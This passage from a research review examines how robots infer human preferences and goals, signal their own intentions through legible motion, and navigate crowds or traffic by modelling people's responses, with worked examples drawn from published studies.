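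With suitable assumptions, inference becomes possible again, but some ambiguity remains. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse partial identifiability, where several reward functions fit even unlimited data. This is harmless if all of them lead to the same result when the robot uses them. If people are noisily rational and the robot knows their full policy, every remaining candidate ranks all policies in the same order, so the robot can safely use any of them in the environment where it learned them. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that this guarantee does not extend to a new environment. If the floors in the man's building are never wet, the robot cannot learn from his behaviour there how much he minds a wet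 floor, and it may guess badly if it moves with him to another building.

Real people are not exactly noisily rational, and Skalse and Abate have worked out how far they can depart from the model before it misleads. The answer depends on what the robot needs to know:

- To find out which behaviour would be best for the person, the robot can rely on the noisily rational model as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often.
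- To rank all possible behaviours correctly, the robot can be wrong about β and nothing else. A wrong β changed how sure the kitchen robot was after one walk, but with the full policy it only rescales the rewards.
- A model in which people always choose perfectly tolerates no error.

The man in the corridor fails the first condition if he would be happier in the short one. He then chooses the worse corridor more often, and the model will mistakenly infer a preference from his habit.

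The robot must also know how actions lead to outcomes and how heavily the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either, however small, can make the inference badly wrong. Suppose the man values a reward one step away at 0.98 of an immediate one, while the robot assumes 0.99. Any reward function can be altered by adding 990 points for entering the long corridor and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.99, the later loss is worth 990, so the changes cancel and the robot treats the altered function as equivalent to the original. At 0.98, the loss is worth only 980, which leaves a bonus of 10 for the long corridor. If the man prefers the short corridor by one point, the altered function reverses his preference. Scaling up both changes makes the error larger,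 however close the two rates are, as long as they differ.

This is a worst case. A robot that favoured modest reward functions would be unlikely to choose one with a bonus of 990 and a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions may remove some of the problem, provided the true one stays among them. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that these results assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have, and often a further technical condition that Hong and Bhatia leave mostly unexamined. A better model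 of people may therefore steadily improve the inferences, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare robots that knew a person's type of irrationality with robots that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the robots' inferences about what the person wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead and headed for a poor reward nearby because a better one was too far away to see. A robot that assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

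### What this means for the sufficiency assumption

Jung objects that the sufficiency assumption implies every misunderstanding comes from a shortage of data, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports this objection. The robot cannot work out where to park, however much data it has. A defender can still make the weaker claim that behaviour and context are enough for an observer who already knows roughly how people choose. The theorem does not refute this claim, which is probably what most roboticists had in mind.

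The proof does not support Jung's more radical claim that behaviour has no settled meaning until somebody responds. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the man has a reward function and ask whether anyone could find it, which places his wants behind his behaviour, much as the inside-out assumption does. One remedy they explore is to examine a person's reasoning as well as their behaviour. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She might want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, even though the two wants are opposites. An observer could distinguish them by following the steps of her reasoning, since she would consider the cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second, but only if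 the observer could tell what each step refers to.

The theorem also applies to a robot that interacts with the man instead of only watching him. Such a robot will learn more of his policy by asking questions, getting in the way or half-raising an arm, but the proof already assumes that it knows the whole policy. Interaction can even make the problem worse, because the robot may cause the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the product. Similarly, if a delivery robot kept parking in the short corridor, the man would take the long one more often, and the robot could mistake this for a preference.

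### When the person knows the robot is learning

All of this assumes that the man goes about his business while a robot watches. If he knows that the robot is trying to learn what he likes, he can help. Even when he is late and would normally hurry down the short corridor, he might take the long one, because losing a minute today will keep the trolley out of his way for months.

Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, describe this situation mathematically. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) credits the framework to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out, a person and a robot take turns acting towards the person's objective, which only the person knows. Both know the robot's starting beliefs about that objective, so both can work out how each action should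 change them. The person's best action therefore depends on what the robot believes as well as on what the person wants. How much the robot learns from an action depends on what the person would have done with a different objective. If the man would have taken the long corridor whatever his objective, the robot learns nothing from seeing him take it.

Assistance games are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument because they add a normative assumption, namely that the person is trying to help the robot learn and is reasonably good at it. Without that assumption, the same lessons would also fit an anti-rational teacher with the opposite objective. The assumption is also risky, since a robot that expects to be taught may mistake an ordinary walk to the office for a lesson. Assistance games no longer treat the robot as a passive observer, but they rely more heavily on the mentalizing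 assumption, because the robot now reasons about a person who is reasoning about the robot.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies what happens when a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. The person has a rule for turning private wants into actions, the assistant has a rule for turning those actions into responses, and efficient algorithms let each side learn a rule that works nearly as well as possible with the other's. What the assistant can infer from an action depends on the pair of rules they arrive at, so it isn't fixed in advance. This is closer to Jung's picture than anything in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, although the person's wants are still fixed beforehand. The algorithms also prescribe how the person learns, and the guarantee may not hold for someone who learns differently.

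Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested a robot team built on the idea of a helpful teacher. Students played a browser game in which they commanded three simulated scouts crossing a dangerous map. The scouts had to balance four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The game showed each player how much each goal mattered, but the scouts had to learn this from the player's decisions to accept or reject their proposed moves.

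The scouts interpreted those decisions in two steps. They first assumed that a player would accept proposals that served the important goals, and then that the player had chosen the combination of acceptances and rejections that would bring the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. The scouts always proposed the plan they currently thought best, even when another plan would have been more informative, because Yuan and colleagues worried that odd proposals would make the team look unreliable and hide what it believed.

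The analysis covered 135 players in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and the third saw a fuller account of gains, costs and the scouts' current view of the priorities. The rank correlation between the scouts' estimates and the true priorities was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts put about three in four pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.2 means three in five, where guessing would get half. The scouts did not learn significantly better with full explanations than with brief ones, and full explanations lengthened the average game from about 22 minutes to 32. They did help players work out what the scouts believed. Trust did not differ between the groups.

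All three groups faced scouts with the same learning method, so the experiment cannot show whether assuming a helpful teacher improved the scouts' learning. Testing that would require a comparison with scouts that used only the first step. The experiment does show that the scouts learned more about the players when the scouts revealed more about themselves. The players had the same accept and reject buttons throughout, but their choices became more informative once they knew why the scouts were proposing each move. An account of what behaviour reveals therefore has to include what the person knows about the observer.

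The game gave players their priorities as a list of percentages, so Yuan and colleagues could check the scouts' estimates against a known answer, which was not possible for the imaginary student in the food-truck experiments. But the man in the corridor has no such list, and may not have thought about which corridor he prefers until a robot leaves a trolley in one of them.

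## How can a robot make its goal clear through movement?

Yuan and colleagues' scouts learned more about players who could see what the scouts were trying to do. A robot that shares a table or a corridor with people also benefits when they understand its goal. It can signal that goal with lights, text or sound, which *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares with expressive body motion. But it has to move anyway, and people tend to see goals in movement. Research on legible motion usually models the person as doing inverse planning, as the kitchen robot did, and has the robot choose movements that make this inference easy.

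### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) combined this distinction with a method for planning movements. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement, while predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two with handwriting. People try to write clearly for others, but in a diary they use their everyday handwriting, which is what a friend who opened the diary would expect to find.

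A robot that moves as people expect does not always make its intentions clear, though roboticists had often assumed it would. It does when only one goal could explain the movement. But if two cups stand close together, the expected paths to them start in almost the same direction, so someone watching a predictable arm cannot tell for some time which cup it will take. To show its goal early, the arm has to swing away from the other cup, a movement that a person who knew the goal would not expect.

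To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to be efficient, and use a cost function to define efficiency, for example as a short path. Costlier paths are exponentially less likely, as in the noisily rational model, except that here the model describes how a person expects the robot to behave. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for each goal is:

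P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost of path so far − lowest cost from Q to goal) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from S to goal)

The formula compares the effort of reaching a goal via the robot's path so far with the effort of going there directly from the start. A goal is probable if the path so far has added little effort to reaching it.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and is reaching for a cup at (1, 4), with another cup at (−1, 4). The observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets, and assumes the robot is more likely to take a shorter path. Both cups are 4.12 units from the start, and the path so far has the same length whichever cup is the target, so these terms cancel and the observer's guess depends only on the remaining distance to each cup.

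| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Point on the way | (0.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Remaining distance to the true goal | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Remaining distance to the rival | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Total path length | 4.12 | 4.56 |

On the straight path, the rival is 0.44 units farther away than the true goal, so an observer would give the true goal a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.44)), or about 0.61. On the exaggerated path, the gap is 1.14 units and the probability rises to about 0.76, which makes the hand's movement more legible. The exaggerated path is also less predictable, because it is about 11% longer and, to someone who already knew the goal, would be only about 0.65 times as likely as the straight one.

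A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, which falls steadily to zero. Early moments count for more because a person who wants to reach for the other cup gains little from learning the robot's goal at the last second. If the hand moves at a constant speed along each path and both paths take the same total time, the straight path scores about 0.58 and the exaggerated path of two straight segments scores about 0.64.

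Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. This optimisation produces an exaggerated bend in the path. Exaggeration is a standard principle of animation, but nobody programmed it into the planner. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* shows that the same mathematics can produce deceptive motion.

### What people expected of HERB

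Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties conflict. They made a predictable and a legible video for each of three characters: a simulated point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Each character reached for one of two objects close together. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came.

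The legible videos scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random moments. The difference between path types was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The effect on ratings of predictability was equally small, at 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The supposedly predictable path matched expectations better for the point robot and the human, but not for HERB. (The p-value printed for the human, 0.28, looks like a misprint, since Dragan and Srinivasa count the result as significant.) Some people drew a straight line for HERB, and others drew something closer to the legible curve. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people, who each imagined a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another thought a robot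 would be more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time. A fourth imagined HERB grasping the bottle from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the other object as a prop. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to its particular observer.

This is a problem for the model of the observer, because the legibility score uses the same cost function. HERB's legible path still helped people guess the goal, probably because swinging away from the other object makes that object a less plausible goal under many different expectations. The method can therefore work even when its model of the observer is wrong. This makes the success of legible motion weak evidence that people infer goals the way the formula describes.

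Exaggeration can also make reaching movements less expressive, as Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) were surprised to find in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*.

### The trust region

In the example with the two cups, the probability of the true goal keeps rising as the hand swings farther to the right. A detour through (10, 2) would make the path nearly five times as long, but the formula would still give the true goal a probability of 0.88 at that point. The formula doesn't penalize the detour because the cost of the path so far is the same for both goals and cancels out. A real observer might think the arm was broken or reaching for something else.

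In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by limiting the cost of a path. They call the permitted range a trust region because the legibility score can be trusted only inside it. To see where the limit should lie, they recruited 320 people online and analysed 297 responses. Each participant saw one of seven paths for the point robot, ranging from the most predictable path to one with a cost limit of 320. Average scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off.

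Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that scores would fall again at high limits, but they did not fall significantly. At a limit of 320, most people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, so the scores were not very informative about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 90 people the first half of a robot's path and then asked them to guess its goal. People who saw the 320 path were less confident than those who saw the 40 path, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

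The follow-up supports the idea of a trust region, although the researchers designed it only after the main study failed to show the predicted drop. It also exposes a limitation that the kitchen robot shared. The formula divides all the probability among a fixed list of goals, so it cannot represent an observer who no longer thinks either cup is the goal. Adding "neither" to the list would help only if the designer could say how people expect a robot to move when it is going for neither cup.

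### Working with the robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, tested motion with people working alongside a robot, which is harder than watching a video. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one it was and collect the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The researchers deliberately made the functional condition hard by generating a few paths and picking the least legible.

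People worked out the robot's goal 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion when the cups were close together, but there was no difference when the cups were far apart. Legible motion did not significantly reduce the total time to complete an order, and in the videos some participants who had guessed early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot.

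Participants also tended to say they would have expected the legible motion, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. When 16 other people watched videos instead of working with the robot, they chose the predictable path as the better match to what they had imagined about 70% of the time. Dragan and colleagues suggest that the tea-makers rationalised whichever motion made their work easier. If so, a questionnaire given after a shared task is a poor way to measure what people expected beforehand, and the observer model depends on those expectations.

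To isolate the effect of motion, the researchers made the participant's choice of ingredients depend on the robot's cup but never required the robot to respond to the participant. Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) tested a two-way arrangement, in which a robot moved legibly or predictably and also recognised where its partner's hand was going. They concluded that this arrangement may encourage more collaborative behaviour.

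### Where the observer is standing

The original formula also assumes that the observer can see exactly where the robot is in three dimensions. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) replaced the path with its projection onto the observer's field of view. A swing to the right is easy to see from above but almost invisible from the side. For an observer at the side, the new planner raised the hand instead, because the farther object appeared higher in that observer's view. If an obstacle hid part of the path, the planner exaggerated the motion only where the observer could see it.

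With a simulated robot arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the planner took account of their viewpoint and 20% when it did not. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing if people were choosing between two objects, as in the paper's illustrations. In a related test with a point robot, exaggerating the movement helped people early on, but some thought the robot was changing goals when it came back down towards the object.

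### Learning legible motion from responses

In all this work, the designers supply a model of what people expect. *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* describes a method that needs no such model, and Busch and colleagues (2017) developed it further in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*. Their humanoid robot reached for one of several coloured buttons, and a person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure which one the robot was reaching for. The robot tried variations of its movement and kept those that led the pair to complete the task quickly and correctly.

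In experiments with 30 people, this reward was enough to produce legible movements. The robot had only a record of how well the task went and no representation of what anybody thought its goal was, so a robot does not need to mentalize to learn to move legibly. However, the people were still guessing the robot's goal, because the task required it.

Busch and colleagues' results also bear on whether behaviour has a meaning of its own. The robot could not have learned these movements without people's responses, which fits Jung's view that designers should look for legibility in interaction. But movements learned with one person were also more legible from the start to people who had played no part in the learning, as a defender of the sufficiency assumption would expect.

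### Passing someone in a hallway

Some recent work still focuses on the robot's path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a planner that lets a designer adjust how legible the robot's motion is, though it was tested only on simulated reaching. Other work changes what the movement is meant to show. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot arm share control, and the arm's movement shows which object it currently predicts the person wants. The person can then correct a wrong prediction before the arm reaches the object.

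Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, asked what a robot should make legible when it meets someone in a hallway. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot:

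- The goal-based version made its destination clear, which in a hallway simply meant driving straight towards the far end.
- The fixed-side version signalled early that it would pass on the left or right, but the researchers chose the side at random.
- The adaptive version predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
- The version called Social Momentum reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from the two parties' movements.
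- The baseline avoided collisions without trying to signal anything.

The goal-based robot did worst. People rated its competence at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.05 for the baseline, 5.66 for the adaptive robot and 5.75 for Social Momentum, though the gap between the goal-based robot and the baseline was not statistically significant. Walkers also changed speed more abruptly around the goal-based robot than around any of the three that signalled a side, and some complained that it ignored where they were. The result makes sense because everybody already knew which end of the hallway the robot was heading for, but they still needed to know which side it would pass on.

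Goyal and colleagues also measured how early the person and robot settled on a comfortable distance before their closest approach. The average was 1.63 seconds before that point for Social Momentum, 1.22 for the fixed-side robot, 1.16 for the adaptive one, 0.28 for the baseline and 0.08 for the goal-based robot. They chose this measure after the fact, because people's reports of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going had not differed between versions.

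The fixed-side robot is the most useful comparison for separating the effect of clear signals from the effect of accommodating the person, because it ignored which side the person preferred. People still settled on a side earlier and walked more smoothly than with the baseline, so early signalling seems to help by itself. But they did not rate the fixed-side robot as more competent than the baseline. The two versions that adapted earned higher ratings, perhaps partly because they got out of the way more, so their advantage cannot be credited to legibility alone.

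In a second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Unlike the first group, they did not rate the robots differently, but they still settled on a side earlier with Social Momentum (2.35 seconds before the closest approach) than with the baseline (0.81 seconds). Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted walkers may rely more on simple motion cues than on explicit inference. If they are right, legible motion can help people who are not consciously working out the robot's intentions. The study did not test this explanation, and people might also infer intentions unconsciously.

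### Is legibility in the motion?

Dragan and Srinivasa rightly describe legibility as a relation between a movement and an observer. In their formula, the same path can be clear to one person and ambiguous to another, depending on which objects are on the table and what the observer expects of the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues added where the observer is standing. Jung's objection that roboticists try to build "inherent legibility" into robot behaviour, as though a movement carried a fixed meaning, is therefore not quite fair to Dragan and Srinivasa.

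Jung can reply that this only adds more context, which the sufficiency assumption already allows for. A planner that knows the possible goals, the observer's expectations and the observer's viewpoint can calculate what the observer will conclude before the robot moves, and nothing the observer does during the movement will change the result. This describes the method better, and it reveals two weaknesses. The list of goals is fixed, which is a problem when people start to think the robot is pursuing neither goal. The method also assumes that the observer never responds, which is acceptable for someone watching a video but not for someone walking towards the robot.

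Like assistance games, the method relies more heavily on the mentalizing assumption than ordinary intention recognition does. Persiani and Hellström write in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* that a robot that plans legibly needs a second-order theory of mind, because it must estimate what the observer thinks the robot's goal is. If the observer has a mistaken idea of what the robot can do, the robot has to make its plan clear in terms of that idea. This is demanding when five people can have five different ideas about how HERB will pick up a bottle. The requirement applies to planning from a model, and Busch and colleagues' robot shows that a robot can avoid it by learning from people's responses.

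The hallway results support Jung's practical advice to make legibility part of the interaction. They give less support to the theory behind it, because the adaptive robot still used the same kind of formula as Dragan and Srinivasa, applied to passing sides instead of destinations. The robot also ran a similar inference on the person's movements to choose its own side. A defender of theory of mind could say that the robot was mentalizing with a better list of goals and updating its inferences more often.

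Social Momentum is harder to fit into Dragan and Srinivasa's definition of legibility as making it easy to infer a goal that the robot already has. At the start of an encounter, the Social Momentum robot had no fixed side to reveal, because the side depended partly on how the person walked. Jung would take this as a small example of meaning potential, the range of things an action could come to mean before someone responds to it. It also fits a less radical view, in which the robot forms an intention during the encounter and then makes it clear through movement.

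## Does coordination require a model of the other's mind?

The Social Momentum robot could settle on a passing side with a walker because its planner accounted for how the two affected each other. Many planners instead treat people as moving obstacles. These planners predict where each person will go, then look for a path that avoids all those places, but a busy room may have no such path.

### The freezing robot problem

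Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that a planner's uncertainty about each pedestrian's position grows the further ahead it predicts, until a pedestrian could be anywhere on the floor. The robot then judges every route unsafe and stops, or makes a long and sometimes dangerous detour, while people walk through the same crowd without trouble.

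Several groups tried to prevent freezing by improving the robot's predictions. Trautman argues that this isn't enough, because the robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast for each pedestrian. Suppose three people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, filling a corridor. A forecast of how they would walk if the robot weren't there shows no gap to pass through. A person in the robot's place would keep going and expect the group to make room. The robot freezes because its forecast leaves out how the group would respond to it.

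Trautman's method predicts everybody's paths together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate forecast for each person, which gives a probability for every smooth path they might take. It then multiplies the forecasts by a term that makes near-collisions unlikely:

P(all paths) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(each person's path) × [1 − α × exp(−distance ÷ 2h²)]

The bracketed term is repeated for every pair at every moment. The number α sets how strongly people avoid one another, and h sets how much room they leave. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, then takes the next step of its own path in that combination.

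Suppose a robot needs to go through a gap that a woman is also approaching. The separate forecast for her gives a 0.8 chance that she walks into the gap and a 0.2 chance that she steps aside. A planner that treats her as an obstacle calculates a 0.8 chance of a blocked path and stops. Suppose also that the bracket is 0.01 when the two would collide and close to 1 otherwise. If the robot goes ahead, the outcome where she walks into the gap gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the outcome where she steps aside gets about 0.2. The chance that she steps aside is then 0.2 ÷ 0.208, or about 0.96, so the robot can go.

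Most of that 0.96 comes from the assumption that she will avoid the robot. If she is looking at her phone, the assumption may be wrong.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs in which a robot crossed six metres of a university cafeteria, mostly during lunch. The method depends on people noticing the robot, and at first they hardly did, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody, neither was managing to avoid the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

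| Planner | Considers several possible destinations for each person | Models mutual adjustment | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at equal crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Yes | No | 63% | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | No | Yes | 28% | 42% |
| Full cooperative | Yes | Yes | 19% | 32% |

The noncooperative planner faced dense crowds more often than the cooperative planners did, so the last column adjusts for crowd density. It applies the cooperative planners' failure rates at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. Some of those rates come from only two or three runs, so the corrected figures are rough. They suggest that the full cooperative planner was about twice as safe as the noncooperative one, whereas Trautman and colleagues report that it was more than three times as safe.

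The noncooperative planner modeled people's intentions in more detail, allowing for each person to be heading for the pizza, the buffet or the soda fountain, while the basic cooperative planner gave each person a single fixed destination. Yet the basic cooperative planner was safer, so in this crowd modeling that people would make room mattered more than modeling where they wanted to go. The full planner's results suggest that modeling destinations helped too.

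Trautman and colleagues also tried a reactive planner, which looked only half a second ahead and slowed down when anyone was in the way. It was safe by design but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The full cooperative planner was nearly as quick as a human operator at most densities.

One customer noticed the robot turning on the spot looking for a clear path and moved around with it, always staying in front. The researchers called this the "robot dance". The cooperative model could not represent what he was doing, because it assumed that everyone wanted to get past.

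### Does better prediction improve navigation?

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023), Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa tested whether a more accurate predictor makes a robot navigate better. They compared a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians with the assumption that each person keeps their current speed and direction, and left the rest of the planner unchanged. The robot crossed a small laboratory space with three cooperative walkers, with one who walked straight at it without giving way, or with one who suddenly turned back.

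When the network made 20 guesses about each person's path, its average error with cooperative walkers was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for the constant-velocity assumption. It was also more accurate with the other two kinds of walker. But with the network's predictions, the robot did not keep significantly farther from people or reach its goal significantly sooner. The study ran only 10 or 20 trials per planner in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

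The network's accuracy advantage may also be smaller than it looks. In their error plots, the researchers scored each set of guesses by the closest one, but a robot cannot know in advance which guess that will be. When the network made a single guess, it was less accurate than assuming constant velocity for the aggressive and distracted walkers.

Poddar and colleagues suggest another reason accuracy didn't help. Their network predicted the robot's movements along with everyone else's. When the planner chose a different movement for the robot, the forecast of how people would move around it no longer applied.

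*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 80 people at sites in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of coloured blocks while a robot repeatedly crossed their paths. Each pair encountered five versions of the robot. One ignored people, another assumed they would stand still, and a third assumed they would move at constant velocity. The fourth used a learned predictor, and the fifth used a planner that assumed people would share the work of avoiding collisions.

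Average prediction error did not reliably indicate how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. The cooperative planner did no better than the simpler ones, and people often failed to reciprocate when the robot cooperated. These findings don't contradict the cafeteria results, because the planners and tasks were different, but they mean a robot cannot count on people to step aside.

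Other results are more favourable to prediction. Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, found that a physical robot moved through crowds more safely and smoothly with a learned predictor than with a constant-velocity one. They also found that prediction accuracy alone did not match performance on the robot, partly because the learned model made broader and more cautious predictions. In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), navigation was best with a model that predicted people's movements jointly, though that model was not consistently more accurate than the other learned models. In *Multi-Transmotion* (2024), adding a predictor reduced a simulated robot's collision rate from 1.93% to 0.39%, but the comparison was only with a robot that had no predictor.

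The usual measure of accuracy averages over every person and every moment, so an error about someone across the room counts as much as an error about someone who is about to step in front of the robot. That would explain why a model can predict better without helping the robot much. None of these studies tested mental-state inference directly, since their predictors forecast positions, not beliefs or desires.

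### Planning around a driver's response

An autonomous car that treats other cars as moving obstacles can get stuck too, or at least become very timid. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan around how the other driver would respond. With x for the current positions and speeds, u_R for the car's planned actions and u_H for the driver's, Sadigh and colleagues write the problem as two nested choices:

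car's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

driver's response u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

R_R is the car's reward and R_H is the driver's. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars. The researchers learned the weights beforehand from people's driving, using inverse reinforcement learning.

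Suppose the car needs to change lanes just ahead of another driver. If its planner treats her speed as fixed, the gap is too small and the car has to merge behind her. The new planner predicts how she would respond if the car moved over. If braking lowers her score by 2 points and a near-collision lowers it by 10, the planner predicts that she will brake, so the car can merge ahead.

The planner also found some less obvious moves. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver into a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody programmed these moves as signals, and the planner has no explicit model of communication. In a user study, the car changed people's driving as intended.

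The calculation assumes that the driver knows the car's plan in advance and chooses the best response to it. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as an approximate Stackelberg game, in which the car leads and the driver follows. A real driver might speed up to close the gap because she expects the car to back off. The model leaves that out, so it mostly represents the car's influence on the driver.

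### Probing a driver

The first method uses one reward function for drivers in general, but a driver looking at a phone will not brake like one watching the road. In a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car tries to find out which kind of driver it is dealing with by taking probing actions, which are chosen partly to see how the other person responds.

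The car keeps a belief b(φ), which is a probability for each driving style φ. After each action by the driver, it updates the belief with the noisily rational model:

new b(φ) ∝ old b(φ) × P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

It then chooses actions that should make it less uncertain, while still pursuing its ordinary goals:

reward = H(old b) − H(new b) + λ × r_goal

H is entropy, which measures the car's uncertainty about the driver's style. It is zero when one style is certain and highest when all styles are equally likely. r_goal covers aims such as avoiding collisions, and λ sets their weight.

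For example, suppose the car initially gives "attentive" and "distracted" equal probability, and the driver model gives these chances of slowing down:

| Car's action | Attentive driver slows | Distracted driver slows | Expected drop in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 bits |
| Nudges into the driver's lane | 0.9 | 0.2 | About 0.4 bits |

Staying in lane tells the car nothing, because both kinds of driver behave alike. If the car nudges over and the driver slows, the probability that she is attentive rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If she doesn't slow, it falls to 0.11. (The published planner simplifies the calculation by assuming, when it looks ahead, that each type of driver makes her single best response.)

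Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. To probe their attention, the car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. Averaged over the probing car and a passive car that only watched, the estimated probability of attentiveness was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's for both groups. The paper shows the size of that advantage only in graphs.

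The study had only eight drivers, and its test statistics are so large that the analysis probably counted many moments from the same driver as separate evidence. It still shows clearly how the method works. Attentive and distracted drivers differed much more in their behavior when the car probed them than when it did not. When a driver seemed distracted, the car moved back into its own lane or backed away from the intersection.

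To represent a distracted driver, the researchers took the learned reward function and reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. In effect, the car treats a driver who hasn't seen it as if she didn't much mind hitting it. She would keep going in either case, just as different explanations fitted the man who always took the long corridor. But the car needs to act differently in the two cases, since sounding the horn should help with a driver who hasn't noticed the car and may do little for one who doesn't care.

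*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended probing to tens of people at once, because the 2016 method is slow even with one person. The robot moves through a crowd and estimates three personality traits for each person. In simulation, probing reduced the error by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9% compared with passive observation. Because uncertainty fell much more than error, the robot's estimates may be overconfident.

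### Is the car mentalizing?

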